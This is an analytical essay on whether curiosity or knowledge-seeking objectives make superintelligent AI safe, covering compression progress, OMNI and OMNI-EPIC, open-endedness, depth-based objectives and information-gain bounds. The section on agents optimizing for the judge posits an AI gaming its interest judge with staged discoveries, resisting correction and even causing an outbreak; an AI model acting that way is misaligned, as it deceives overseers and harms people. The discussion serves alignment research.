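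A more basic problem with Musk's central comparison is that an AI that wants to learn as much as possible has more options than humanity or an empty planet, even if humanity may well be the more interesting of the two. Alexander asks whether humans would also be more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, or whether the AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. He also points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. To show that curiosity would protect people, Musk needs the much stronger claim that free and healthy humans are among the most informative things the AI could make with the same matter and energy.

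Adding truth-seeking to curiosity does not stop an AI from pursuing trivia. A truth-seeking AI would try to avoid false beliefs, but a fact about the number in a sealed box is as true as the law of gravity. If "interesting" means interesting to people, Earth is more interesting than Mars or the box. But then the goal already includes a human judgment of what matters, and someone has to decide whose judgment to use.

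### A reply to the puzzle device

Someone who shares Schmidhuber's view could answer Yudkowsky and Rayhawk that a sealed box teaches the agent nothing about anything else, not even about the next box, whereas discoveries about the real world build on each other. Kepler's ellipses helped Newton, and the small errors in Newton's predictions gave Einstein something to explain. On this view, an agent that plans for its whole life should prefer a world in which each answer makes further answers possible, and it should be careful with the most intricate parts of that world, including living things.

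This reply assumes that the agent's goal counts bits whatever they are about (premise 1) and that a capable agent will use the source that needs the fewest resources (premise 4). It contradicts the claim that arbitrary facts take fewer resources per bit than the facts people care about (premise 3). If living people are an essential part of the rich world, it also contradicts the claim that the agent can do without them (premise 5), though that still requires ruling out simulations.

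Schmidhuber's formula gives the reply some support. When the agent finds a law, it earns credit for every stored observation that the law helps compress, although the formula contains no bonus for connecting one subject with another. The agent also maximizes the sum of its future rewards, so it has a reason to value a discovery that will lead to others.

Adding up the rewards over the agent's whole life, however, gives a less favourable result. The description of the agent's history gets longer when new data arrive and shorter when the compressor improves. Only the shortening counts towards the score, so if the agent starts with an empty record:

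total reward = bits the data took up on arrival − bits they take up at the end

For the thousand falling apples, this again gives 14,500 bits. Suppose the agent then watches another thousand apples. It already knows the law, so each apple takes up only 5 bits when it is recorded and still takes up 5 at the end, which means the second thousand apples bring no reward. If the agent had recorded a million apples before it discovered gravity, the same law would have brought a reward of almost 15 million bits.

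So the formula rewards the agent when a law explains past data, but not when it predicts new data. A scientist would count the second thousand apples as a success for the theory, but the agent would find them dull. Its ideal data look random when they arrive and later prove to be simple. The puzzle device supplies such data, and nearly every bit of its output adds to the agent's reward. No natural source could yield much more reward per recorded bit. The real world can be a better source only if it supplies such data using fewer resources, or if it makes the agent so much more capable that the difference in resources stops mattering.

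A defender can make the second possibility sound plausible with some arithmetic. Suppose that a year spent on boxes saves 500,000 times as many bits as a year spent on science, but that the savings from science double every ten years while those from boxes stay the same. Science would catch up after about 190 years, which is a short time for an agent planning for billions of years. But the savings from boxes would probably grow too, because better physics leads to better computers, which can fill more boxes. The agent might do a great deal of science for this reason and then use the results to build puzzle machines.

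A listener gets bored with a song because it has become predictable. The contents of a new box are as unpredictable as those of the first, so the defender can't expect the agent to get bored with boxes for the same reason. Schmidhuber says on the podcast that the depth of an insight is the amount of compression progress. By that standard, learning one seed is a far deeper insight than discovering gravity was in the apple example.

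Another of Schmidhuber's designs, PowerPlay, which he describes on the podcast, looks more promising for the reply. It invents problems together with their solutions. Each new problem must be one the current solver cannot handle, and the improved solver must still solve all the old ones. But PowerPlay could still give credit for every box, even though opening another one is hardly a new kind of task. The old solver could not state the contents of box number 1,001 from memory, and nothing in the rule prevents this from counting as a new problem.

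PowerPlay also chooses the new problem it can add to its repertoire fastest, which favours trivia. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, asked whether such a system could get stuck like an academic who spends a career on minor questions. Schmidhuber replied that it could not, because the system always has to go a little beyond what it can already do. This requirement ensures that each problem is new, but a career of minor questions can also meet it.

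Schmidhuber thinks that an artificial scientist needs the freedom to choose its own questions, and that AIs without this freedom will never become as smart as those that have it. He therefore can't easily answer the objection by forbidding self-posed puzzles. If a designer changed the score to reward depth, the reply would work much better, but it would no longer defend the original goal, which counts every bit equally.

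## The case for weighting knowledge by human interest

Supporters of weighted curiosity agree with Yudkowsky that an agent rewarded only for learning would drift towards trivia. They think designers can correct this by adding a judgment of what is worth learning.

Looks suggested a simple version in the same two pages that describe the seed-revealing device. He would give each kind of data a weight in advance, which amounts to this score:

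score = Σ weight of the subject × bits saved on that subject

Pseudorandom strings would have zero weight, while books and pictures of human faces would have positive weights. Opening a box would therefore earn nothing, however many bits it saved. Looks calls the result less elegant than pure compression progress but perhaps more practical. He thinks human curiosity already works this way. People are especially interested in faces and relationships, and he argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are rooted in bodily experience.

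The difficulty is deciding what the weights apply to. An encrypted novel, for example, looks like any other pseudorandom string until the agent gets the key. If the weight depends on how data looks before decryption, the agent gets no credit for deciphering a real historical document. If it depends on the decrypted contents, the agent can earn credit by encrypting novels it has already read and then decrypting them. A person would see the difference between these two cases at once, but it is hard to state as a rule about kinds of data.

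### A language model as the judge

Zhang and colleagues gave up on rules of this sort. They argue that researchers have repeatedly tried to define interest with a formula, and that systems optimizing the formula have produced something else. Instead, they ask a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing about what people find interesting or boring. Their system, OMNI, uses the model to help choose an agent's next task:

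1. The system tracks how often the agent succeeds at each task, using a recent average and a slower one.
2. The gap between the two averages measures learning progress. A drop in success counts as well as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
3. The system takes the unsorted task the agent does best, labels it interesting, and asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. It repeats this until it has sorted every task.
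4. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

The second step magnifies changes at low success rates. In OMNI's formula, an improvement from 10% to 20% counts about thirteen times as much as one from 80% to 90%.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, they removed the need to find food and fight enemies, which left 15 interesting tasks among more than a thousand others. BabyAI is a small grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks were each a sequence of up to five instructions, such as picking up an object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, so the language model invented tasks instead of sorting a list.

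They compared OMNI with an agent that chose tasks at random and one that followed learning progress alone, running each method ten times. The table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
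| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

On the interesting Crafter tasks, the average success rate was 10% with random task selection, 52% with learning progress and 78% with OMNI. Boring tasks did distract the agent that followed learning progress. Whenever its success at one of them changed, it practised that task more, although the task added little to what it could do.

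Surprisingly, the OMNI agent also learned more of the boring tasks, probably because they were variations on the interesting ones. An agent that can collect one piece of iron, for example, can usually collect two. The result wouldn't carry over to trivia unrelated to anything useful, such as the number in a sealed box, because learning to mine iron doesn't help an agent guess it.

To test how well the language model judged interest, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an oracle, a stand-in for a perfect judge. The agents did about equally well with either. The model also worked when the boring tasks were two interesting tasks joined together, or an old task under a new name, such as gathering wood instead of collecting it. However, the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and in Crafter and BabyAI they gave the model worked examples of similar judgments. The experiments show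 that a language model can extend a human judgment from a few examples to many cases, but they provide less evidence that it can tell what people care about without being shown.

In the kitchen, the language model had no examples. But the competing agents had to practise randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Many of these were too hard for a beginner, while the language model suggested simpler tasks such as picking up a knife. OMNI's lead of 13 tasks to 2 may therefore be due as much to how difficult the tasks were as to how interesting they were.

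A judge that compares each task with what the agent can already do has an advantage over a fixed list of weights, because it can recognise repetition. If an agent has already opened a thousand boxes, Schmidhuber's PowerPlay might still accept the next box as a new problem, while a language model told about the first thousand would probably rate it as boring.

The size of the penalty matters too. Multiplying by 0.001 works in OMNI partly because learning progress is the difference between two success rates and so cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of bits saved has no limit. With the same penalty, a box that saved 8 billion bits would still score 8 million, about 550 times the score for the law of gravity in the apple example. An agent scored in bits would need either a weight of zero for trivia, as Looks proposed, or a limit on its score from any one subject.

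### Inventing new worlds

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), gave the language model much more freedom. The model proposes a task in words, then writes a program that creates a simulated world for the task and rewards a simulated robot for progress. The system then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise the robot trains on it. The system keeps a record of successes and failures to guide later proposals.

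In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system created a harder bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. In total, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one as uninteresting.

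Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without any judgment of how interesting tasks were. To measure variety, they placed every task on a two-dimensional map according to its description and code, and counted how many squares each system filled. The full system filled significantly more. This measure doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, but it rewards difference, so a different pointless task in every square would get a perfect score. The full system also produced more tasks that the robot could learn and that a language model rated as interesting. That result is weaker evidence, because a language model's opinion of interest also helped choose the tasks.

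Some of the tasks resemble ones OMNI was supposed to avoid. Several involve fetching things and differ in the setting, number of objects or time limit. Faldor and colleagues see these variations as useful because they could make a robot more adaptable. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had treated a change of number as the standard example of a boring variation. Both choices are reasonable, since whether fetching three objects instead of one is trivial depends on what someone wants the robot to learn.

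### Interesting to whom

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this dependence formally. Under its definition, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing items, such as aircraft designs, theorems or game strategies, that are both novel and learnable to a particular observer. The observer studies the items in order and tries to predict later ones, and a formula called the loss measures how bad each prediction is. L(t, T) is the expected loss on item T after the observer has seen the first t items.

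- The system is novel if there is always a harder item to come. For every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- The system is learnable if seeing more items always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A series of aircraft designs might be novel to a mouse, but the mouse can't learn from them. An engineering student may find them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien may understand them perfectly and find nothing new.

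Static fails this test because the observer soon learns how random it is, and after that it never gets harder to predict. A television that switches to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails too, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. Sealed boxes fail for the same reason if each has a fresh random seed. Hughes and colleagues' definition therefore excludes a row of such boxes, although compression progress rewards it very highly.

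But it doesn't exclude all trivia. A machine could write an endless chronicle of made-up kings. Each volume would refer back to all the earlier ones, so reading those would make it easier to predict, but each would also introduce more new characters than the last, so the volumes would keep getting harder. The chronicle would be open-ended for an observer whose loss counts every wrong word, but a doctor whose loss counts only mistakes about disease would have nothing to learn from it. Whether the chronicle is worth studying or trivial depends only on the choice of loss.

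Hughes and colleagues call the observer a "free parameter of great importance" and say that the interesting features of an item are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. For AI research they give priority to human observers, because the aim is to produce things that are valuable to people. They also warn that in a field as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may drift into producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They consider it an unsolved problem to steer such a system effectively without making it less open-ended.

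### Measuring a future against human history

*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a proposal on LessWrong, tries to build the human observer into the goal in a different way, by scoring the future according to how much it owes to humanity. The goal is meant to make an all-powerful machine preserve human history and let it continue. It relies on logical depth, a measure of complexity due to Charles Bennett. The depth of an object x, written D(x), is roughly the least time a computer needs to produce x from a description with no redundancy.

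A deep object, such as a list of answers to very hard logic puzzles, takes a long calculation to produce. A row of 1s is shallow because a very short program prints it quickly. A row of random digits is also shallow because the program only has to contain the digits and print them. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow too, since a computer with the seed can produce it quickly. Rewarding depth therefore avoids rewarding pseudorandom output, one of the easiest kinds of trivia to produce.

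The first formula divided D(u/h) by D(u), where u describes the whole universe at some future time, h describes humanity now, and D(u/h) is the depth of u for a computer that already has h. This was a mistake, because the ratio is highest when knowing about humanity does not help at all. The follow-up, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced it with

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

A future's score is the computing time saved by starting from h, a description of humanity, instead of from scratch. Suppose, in made-up units, that producing h from scratch takes 100. A future in which human culture has kept developing might take 300 from scratch but only 200 starting from h, so it scores 100. A future of self-copying machines that have erased every trace of people might take 300 either way, so it scores 0.

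The formula separates these two futures as intended, but it also limits how high any future can score. In the original thread, the proposer notes that having a description saves at most roughly the time needed to compute it. So g(u) can never be much higher than D(h), which is 100 in the example. A universe containing only a perfect record of present-day humanity would take 100 to compute from scratch and almost nothing to compute from h, so it would also score about 100. The machine could therefore do as well by keeping only that record as by letting people live.

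A reader of the follow-up found another dull solution. The machine could run h through a scrambling function repeatedly and fill the universe with the result. If there is no shortcut, this universe is easier to compute with h than without it, though nobody could recognise anything human in it. The proposer was not convinced and asked for a fuller argument. But suppose the scrambling adds 200 units of work. The result then takes 300 units to compute from scratch and 200 from h, the same as the future in which culture continues.

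The proposer claims that h already contains human values, because a complete description of people's brains and culture must include them. That is plausible, but the formula doesn't distinguish the values in h from bare facts. Another reader objected that the proposal depends almost entirely on h, and that anyone able to write such a description could tell the machine directly not to let humanity cease to exist. A more general objection is that depth doesn't measure value. According to *Measuring Complexity*, it measures how much work something took to make, which sometimes goes along with value but doesn't guarantee it.

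### Whether human interest suits a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will work everywhere. OMNI in effect selects what a human would want to learn next. People and AI systems learn in different ways and know different things, so a subject that teaches a person a great deal may teach a machine very little, and a machine might learn a lot from years of traffic recordings that would bore a person. They add that a language model has no special knowledge of what it could itself learn, and that in fields people have not explored it may be unable to tell which directions are promising.

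For Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI partly answers this objection. It uses the agent's own successes and failures to work out what the agent can learn, and uses the language model only to judge what is worth learning. The objection is stronger for the kitchen environment and OMNI-EPIC, where a language model also has to guess which new tasks will suit the agent.

The objection also assumes that the aim is to make a system more capable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a measure of interest that predicts future compression progress, so they would consider a judge mistaken if it rejected a subject the machine could have learned from. But if the aim is to keep the agent away from trivia, the judge is supposed to reject some learnable subjects, including the boxes, which their measure would let back in.

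Human judgment can still miss subjects that seem dull but turn out to be important. Zhang and colleagues reply that people can often sense potential before they know where it leads, as scientists do when they explore a new area. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a language model might extend this sense beyond human knowledge if it could consult a growing record of discoveries, but they leave the question to future research. If it can't, weighted curiosity would protect the agent from trivia partly by keeping it close to what people already find interesting.

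### When the agent optimizes for the judge

A capable agent might also find dull inputs that the judge rates highly. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and predict that any model of interest will show flaws once a system optimizes against it. If someone trained a task generator to maximize the judge's ratings, a high rating might eventually stop indicating that a task was interesting.

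Neither experiment tested whether an agent would exploit the judge's mistakes. The Crafter agent had no influence on the list of tasks the language model sorted, and nobody trained the OMNI-EPIC generator to pass the second check. An agent with weighted curiosity as its final goal would have a strong reason to search for those mistakes. Suppose the judge overrates only one subject in a million. An agent that can consider a billion subjects would find a thousand overrated ones, and it could choose whichever provided bits with the least effort. The result would be a version of Alexander's curiosity-superstimulus that exploits the judge instead of the formula.

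The agent might not need to lie to the judge. It could simulate a simple society, have it write letters, encrypt them, destroy the society and reveal the keys. It could then truthfully report that it had deciphered the letters of a lost civilisation, which would fascinate most people. A careful judge could learn to reject this trick, but the agent could then look for another.

Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with human feedback as often as necessary. This could work well as long as people can recognise dull discoveries. But Hughes and colleagues point out that people find it harder to give useful guidance as a system's products become more complex. A powerful agent might also resist a correction that made its main subject of study worthless. To avoid this, its goal would have to refer to what people would judge interesting after reflection, rather than to the current judge's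 ratings.

### Whether this is still a goal of knowledge

An agent with simple weights would still want only to learn, though perhaps about fewer things. A boy who loves dinosaur facts, for example, has a kind of weighted curiosity, and nobody would call it a moral outlook.

Weighting knowledge by human interest does not make the agent safe, because people are interested in plagues, shipwrecks and murders. A judge that had learned from their writing might rate the spread of a new disease through an isolated town as very interesting, and an agent that relied on that rating would have a reason to start an outbreak. The weighting changes premise 1, that the goal counts bits whatever they are about, and it could make the resulting knowledge more valuable, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people healthy or free.

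Designers could instruct the judge to consider more than interest. OMNI already instructs its judge to look for tasks that are "worth learning", and a judge could interpret that as excluding discoveries that hurt someone. But it would have to weigh a discovery against pain, freedom and fairness, which requires a large part of human values. Musk hoped that curiosity would spare designers the job of putting morality into an AI, but they would have to do that job here. If they could do it reliably, they would have little reason to multiply the judge's score by a number of bits.

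## Whether learnable facts ever run out

Premise 2 of the argument is that learnable facts do not run out. If an agent that simply wants to learn would soon run out of trivia, nobody would need to weight its curiosity. Whether the premise is true depends on the agent's computing power, because a bounded agent can learn by working things out as well as by observing, while an ideal agent can learn only by observing.

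### A budget fixed by the prior

The standard model of an ideal agent that seeks information is the one that Orseau and colleagues described in 2013. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. The list may be infinite, and a hypothesis may involve chance. Each hypothesis ν has a prior probability w(ν). For a given plan of action, ν(e) is the probability of seeing a sequence of observations e if ν is true. The agent's own probability for that sequence, ξ(e), is the average of all the ν(e), weighted by the priors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a general formula for the agent's goal. At the start of the agent's life it comes to

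value of a plan = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

The first sum runs over the hypotheses and the second over all the sequences the agent might observe in its lifetime. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction, the ratio in brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the plan's value is 0. The agent therefore ignores a coin that it knows to be fair.

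The formula also limits how much the agent can expect to learn. Because ξ(e) is a weighted average that includes ν(e), it is at least w(ν) times ν(e), so the ratio can never exceed 1/w(ν). If ν is true, the expected gain is therefore at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, however long the agent lives. Averaging over the hypotheses gives

total expected gain ≤ Σ w(ν) log₂(1/w(ν))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior, the same H that measured uncertainty before. For the agent that thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, this entropy is one bit. The first toss provides an expected 0.31 bits, the second 0.24 and the third 0.17. After ten tosses the expected total is 0.994 bits, and further tosses can never raise it above 1.

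The agent can't exceed the limit on total information gain by collecting the same facts in smaller pieces or in a different order. By the chain rule of information theory, the expected gain from a series of observations equals the expected gain from the first, plus the expected gain from the second given the first, and so on. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures information gain as this rule requires, relative to the data the agent already has.

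Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, rely on the same limit in designing a cautious agent. Their agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They require its priors to have finite entropy, which leaves "only finite information to gain", so the agent depends on the mentor less and less.

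An infinite list of possibilities can still have a small entropy. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, one quarter to it ringing at the first opportunity, one eighth to it ringing at the second, and so on. The agent can first press a button that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or it can play with a display of random digits and colours while it waits. Either way, it gains exactly two bits over an unlimited life, the entropy of its prior. The display adds nothing because the agent already knows the rule that produces the random digits.

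In this example, the amount left to learn shrinks but never reaches zero. After ten opportunities pass without the alarm ringing, an agent that skipped the button is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. It has only about 0.013 bits left to learn about the machine, but it will keep watching if it has nothing else to learn from.

Some measures of learning have no fixed budget of this kind. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can either learn four bits at once or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Information gain scores the first option 4 and the second 3. An alternative measure, which adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, scores the first 1.875 and the second 3. An agent maximizing that measure could get a higher score from a small supply of facts by learning them slowly.

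### Whether a puzzle is a fact or a game of chance

An ideal agent learns nothing by running a program that it can already simulate, because all of its hypotheses predict the same output, just as they all give 56 for 7 times 8. The agent therefore learns nothing from much of the trivia described so far, including the patterns that Rule 110 makes from a known starting row and the factors of a sixty-digit number. It can learn from a puzzle it sets itself only if the puzzle contains something it cannot calculate.

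Suppose radioactive decay produces the number in a sealed box. The agent has its hypotheses about how the whole world works before it acts. If decay is random, a number that appears later is just one of the outcomes a hypothesis allows. Learning it doesn't favour one hypothesis over another, so the agent gains nothing. The 256 bits per box that an ideal agent seemed able to gain depended on it having a separate hypothesis for each possible seed.

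The agent might instead suspect that decay follows from some hidden condition that has existed all along. The number in the box would then be a fact about the world, and learning it would bring 256 bits. The agent's expected gain from opening the box is 256 bits times the probability it gives to this explanation, or 128 bits if it thinks a hidden condition and pure chance are equally likely. Opening the box doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict a number without any pattern. The agent's gain from such a puzzle therefore depends on the prior it started with. *AIXIjs* calls knowledge an objective quantity, but only "up to a choice of model class and prior".

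If hidden conditions exist, the agent may not need the box, since it can look for other hidden conditions directly. For example, a kilogram of natural silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, mostly of one isotope with two rarer ones mixed in. The arrangement of these isotopes is a real fact about that piece of silicon, and recording it would take about 10²⁵ bits. Even at a billion bits per second, reading it would take about 300 million years. An ideal agent might therefore have little use for puzzle machines, but it could still spend its time on facts nobody has reason to care about.

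### Priors with infinite entropy

A designer can choose a prior with finite entropy, but the best-known general prior has infinite entropy. The difference shows up when an agent opens one box after another. Suppose the agent believes that hidden conditions determine the numbers in the first N boxes and that chance produces the rest, but it does not know N. The nth box is then worth 256 bits times the probability that N is at least n. The table compares a prior in which this probability is 1/n with one in which it is 1/n².

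| Boxes opened | Total expected gain with 1/n | Total expected gain with 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,916 bits | 421 bits |
| 1 million | 3,685 bits | 421 bits |
| No limit | Infinite | 421 bits |

The agent gains less from each successive box under the first prior, but its total gain has no upper limit. Under the second prior, it gains almost nothing after the first few hundred boxes.

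Orseau and colleagues were especially interested in a prior based on Ray Solomonoff's proposal that simpler hypotheses should be more probable. Leike and Hutter define the weight of a hypothesis under this prior as 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. This prior gives at least a fixed share of its weight to every pattern of belief that a computer can calculate, including the one in the middle column of the table. Its entropy is therefore infinite, and the limit on total gain disappears.

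Researchers keep the total information an agent can gain finite in several ways. Leike and Hutter give the agent a finite lifetime, and so does *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The agent's observations then limit the total. If each observation carries 8 bits, the agent cannot gain more than 8 bits per step on average, whatever its prior. Viteri and colleagues discount later information in some of their comparisons, which keeps the total finite for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues instead require a prior with finite entropy.

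Even when the expected total is infinite, the agent's expected gain is finite under each hypothesis. If hypothesis ν is true, the expected gain is at most log₂(1/w(ν)), which for Solomonoff's prior is K(ν) bits, the length of ν's shortest description. In a world whose shortest description takes a million bits, the agent can therefore expect to learn at most about a million bits. The total is infinite because it averages over ever more complicated worlds, just as a lottery can have an infinite average prize although every winner gets a finite sum.

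Strictly speaking, premise 2 is false for an ideal agent, because the facts eventually run out in any world on its list. But the prediction that such an agent would waste the future requires only that worthless facts last as long as the matter and energy the agent needs to collect them. One kilogram of silicon holds enough such facts to keep a fast instrument busy for hundreds of millions of years.

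### Learning by computing

Nobody could build the ideal agent. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal one by producing a series of guesses that eventually become right, but the program can never determine when this has happened. Leike and Hutter could not show that the same is possible for a perfectly optimal agent. Any real agent has limited computing power, so it can learn something new by doing a calculation.

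*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a system that learned to play games such as chess at a superhuman level without human data. The rules of the games and the learning method are both simple to describe. According to classical information theory, a fixed calculation cannot add information, so the trained system would contain hardly any information beyond the rules and method. Finzi and colleagues think this clearly misses what AlphaZero learned.

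One proposal is to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing time. The observer looks for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the details it leaves unexplained. The size of that model is the data's epiplexity, which represents the structure the observer can learn. The unexplained remainder is the time-bounded entropy. A researcher can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data, plotting how its error falls, and measuring the area between that curve and the final error.

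Conway's Game of Life shows how simple rules can lead to a large model. Cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with limited computing power does better to learn about the objects that form in the grid, such as gliders, small groups of cells that travel across it. Its model can therefore contain much more structure than the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity doesn't measure whether this structure is relevant to any particular task. As a goal, it would reward an agent for studying the gliders of one arbitrary rule after another.

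The same goal would make sealed boxes much less attractive. Without the seed, pseudorandom output is almost all time-bounded entropy, so there is little structure to learn. With the seed, the whole model is the generator and the seed, which took 10,256 bits in the gigabyte example, compared with the 8 billion bits of compression progress an agent could make. The agent would need to learn the generator only once, so each later box would add at most 256 bits.

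Finzi and colleagues also note that the order of the data matters to a bounded observer, although the chain rule makes it irrelevant to an ideal one. The sealed box, for example, is rewarding only if the gigabyte comes before the seed.

When an agent runs a random program itself, the program is already a short description of the output, so the agent can make compression progress only by finding a shorter one. It could avoid this limit by having a device run a program it hasn't seen and show it the output. If its score also penalized running time, the agent could do well without the device, because a rule about how gliders move can replace millions of steps of simulation.

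### More questions than answers

Programs give a bounded agent an endless supply of questions. The best known, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case.

1. Assume that there is a program H that always answers the question correctly.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text.
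3. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong. No such H can exist.

The proof applies to any agent that is a program. However much the agent learns, there will always be questions about programs that its methods cannot settle. But an agent gains nothing from a question until it has some way to answer it. It can run a program and wait, and if the program stops, it has the answer. If the program keeps running, the agent cannot tell by waiting whether it will ever stop. It can prove that some programs loop forever, but no method of proof will work for all of them.

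The answers also contain much less information than the number of questions suggests. There are about a billion programs exactly 30 bits long, and we can ask of each whether it stops, but the answers together contain only about 30 bits of information. Someone who knew how many of the programs stop could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, then conclude that the rest never will. A bounded agent usually can't do this, because it doesn't know the number and may be unable to wait long enough. The longest time a program of a given length can run before stopping is called the Busy Beaver function, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

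Still, an agent could answer plenty of questions. About 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits could serve as programs. An agent that gave each a brief trial, at a rate of a billion per second, would need about 80 trillion years to try them all, and every extra bit of length would double the number of strings. A bounded agent would run out of energy for computing long before it had tried every program.

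The agent would find it harder to know which programs to try. Viteri and colleagues prove that, even when there are only two possible worlds, if a score consistently favours better exploration, no algorithm can work out how well every possible plan would score. The agent has to judge from experience which objects are likely to teach it more if it keeps studying them.

### When to give up on an object

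That judgment is the subject of the theorem by Herrmann and Schmidhuber about how quickly the hope of further compression fades. They imagine a learner that tries out models of an object in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. A breakthrough is a model that shortens the total description of the object. If the last breakthrough came at a complexity of m bits, and the learner has now tried models of up to t bits, then

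chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

The stagnation length is t − m. If it grows by ten bits, the chance falls to about a thousandth of what it was. The formula leaves out a correction that can be as large as some power of the object's length. For an object a million bits long, the learner therefore can't conclude much until the stagnation length is well above 20, which is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million.

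The result also depends on what kinds of objects the learner expects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, using the image of a monkey at a keyboard. Under the length prior, the monkey types the object itself, so long objects are improbable. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program that produces the object, so objects with short programs are more probable. The speed prior also penalizes programs that take a long time to run.

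The table applies their approximations to an example where the learner has tried models of up to 200 bits and its best description so far is 1,000 bits long.

| Prior | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected final length if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Falls exponentially | About 998 bits |
| Algorithmic | Falls exponentially, but is about 800 times higher | About 600 bits |
| Speed | About zero | About 600 bits |

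With the length prior, even a successful learner should expect to save only about two more bits. With the algorithmic prior, success is more likely and saves many more bits, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times greater. With the speed prior, the learner should treat its current description as final, because a shorter one that takes a very long time to find is extremely improbable.

Under the length and algorithmic priors, the time since the last breakthrough matters most, while the size of that breakthrough and the number of earlier ones hardly matter. Some practical systems do the reverse and return to whatever brought the most progress last time.

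One weakness of the theorem is that it measures effort by the complexity of the models. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function to convert this measure into running time, but they acknowledge that most of the resulting times are physically impossible. They therefore tested the idea by running every program up to a certain size in three simple systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program.

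| System | What counted as a program | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Sets of rules with a combined length of up to 13 symbols | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | The first 25 cells of a row of 512 | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Up to 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

A 2-tag system rewrites a word by repeatedly removing its first two symbols and adding others at the end that depend on the first symbol. Brainfuck is a programming language with only eight instructions, of which Herrmann and Schmidhuber used seven. Several programs often produced the same output, some short and slow and others longer and faster, so the researchers could see how the shortest available description of that output shrank as they allowed more steps.

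In all three systems, the average amount of compression still to come fell towards zero as more time passed since the last breakthrough. Progress was again most likely to continue under the algorithmic prior. The main difference from the theory was that there was still some chance of progress under the speed prior. In Rule 110, the two priors gave similar results, because interesting patterns there take time to form and no program finishes very quickly.

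The agreement between such different systems is good evidence for the general trend. But these programs are tiny, and the trend may not hold for objects with many levels of structure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect it doesn't. They expect a long record of discoveries about living things or the weather to be a better sign of further discoveries than the theorem allows.

### Moving on to the next program

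The theorem concerns a learner that stays with one object. An agent that can switch objects will treat a long stretch without progress as a reason to try another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one new program in a hundred leads to a breakthrough and that each breakthrough saves 50 bits. The agent gains half a bit per program on average. After 29,000 programs, it will have gained as much as it did from the law of gravity in the apple example, despite giving up on nearly all of them.

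The average might fall as the agent learns more. Many short programs produce the same output, and an agent that has studied gliders in one run of Rule 110 already knows much about the next run. It could switch to longer programs, but their new patterns might take more effort to find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's experiments cannot settle this, because they measure progress on each output separately and don't test whether learning about one leaves less to learn about the others.

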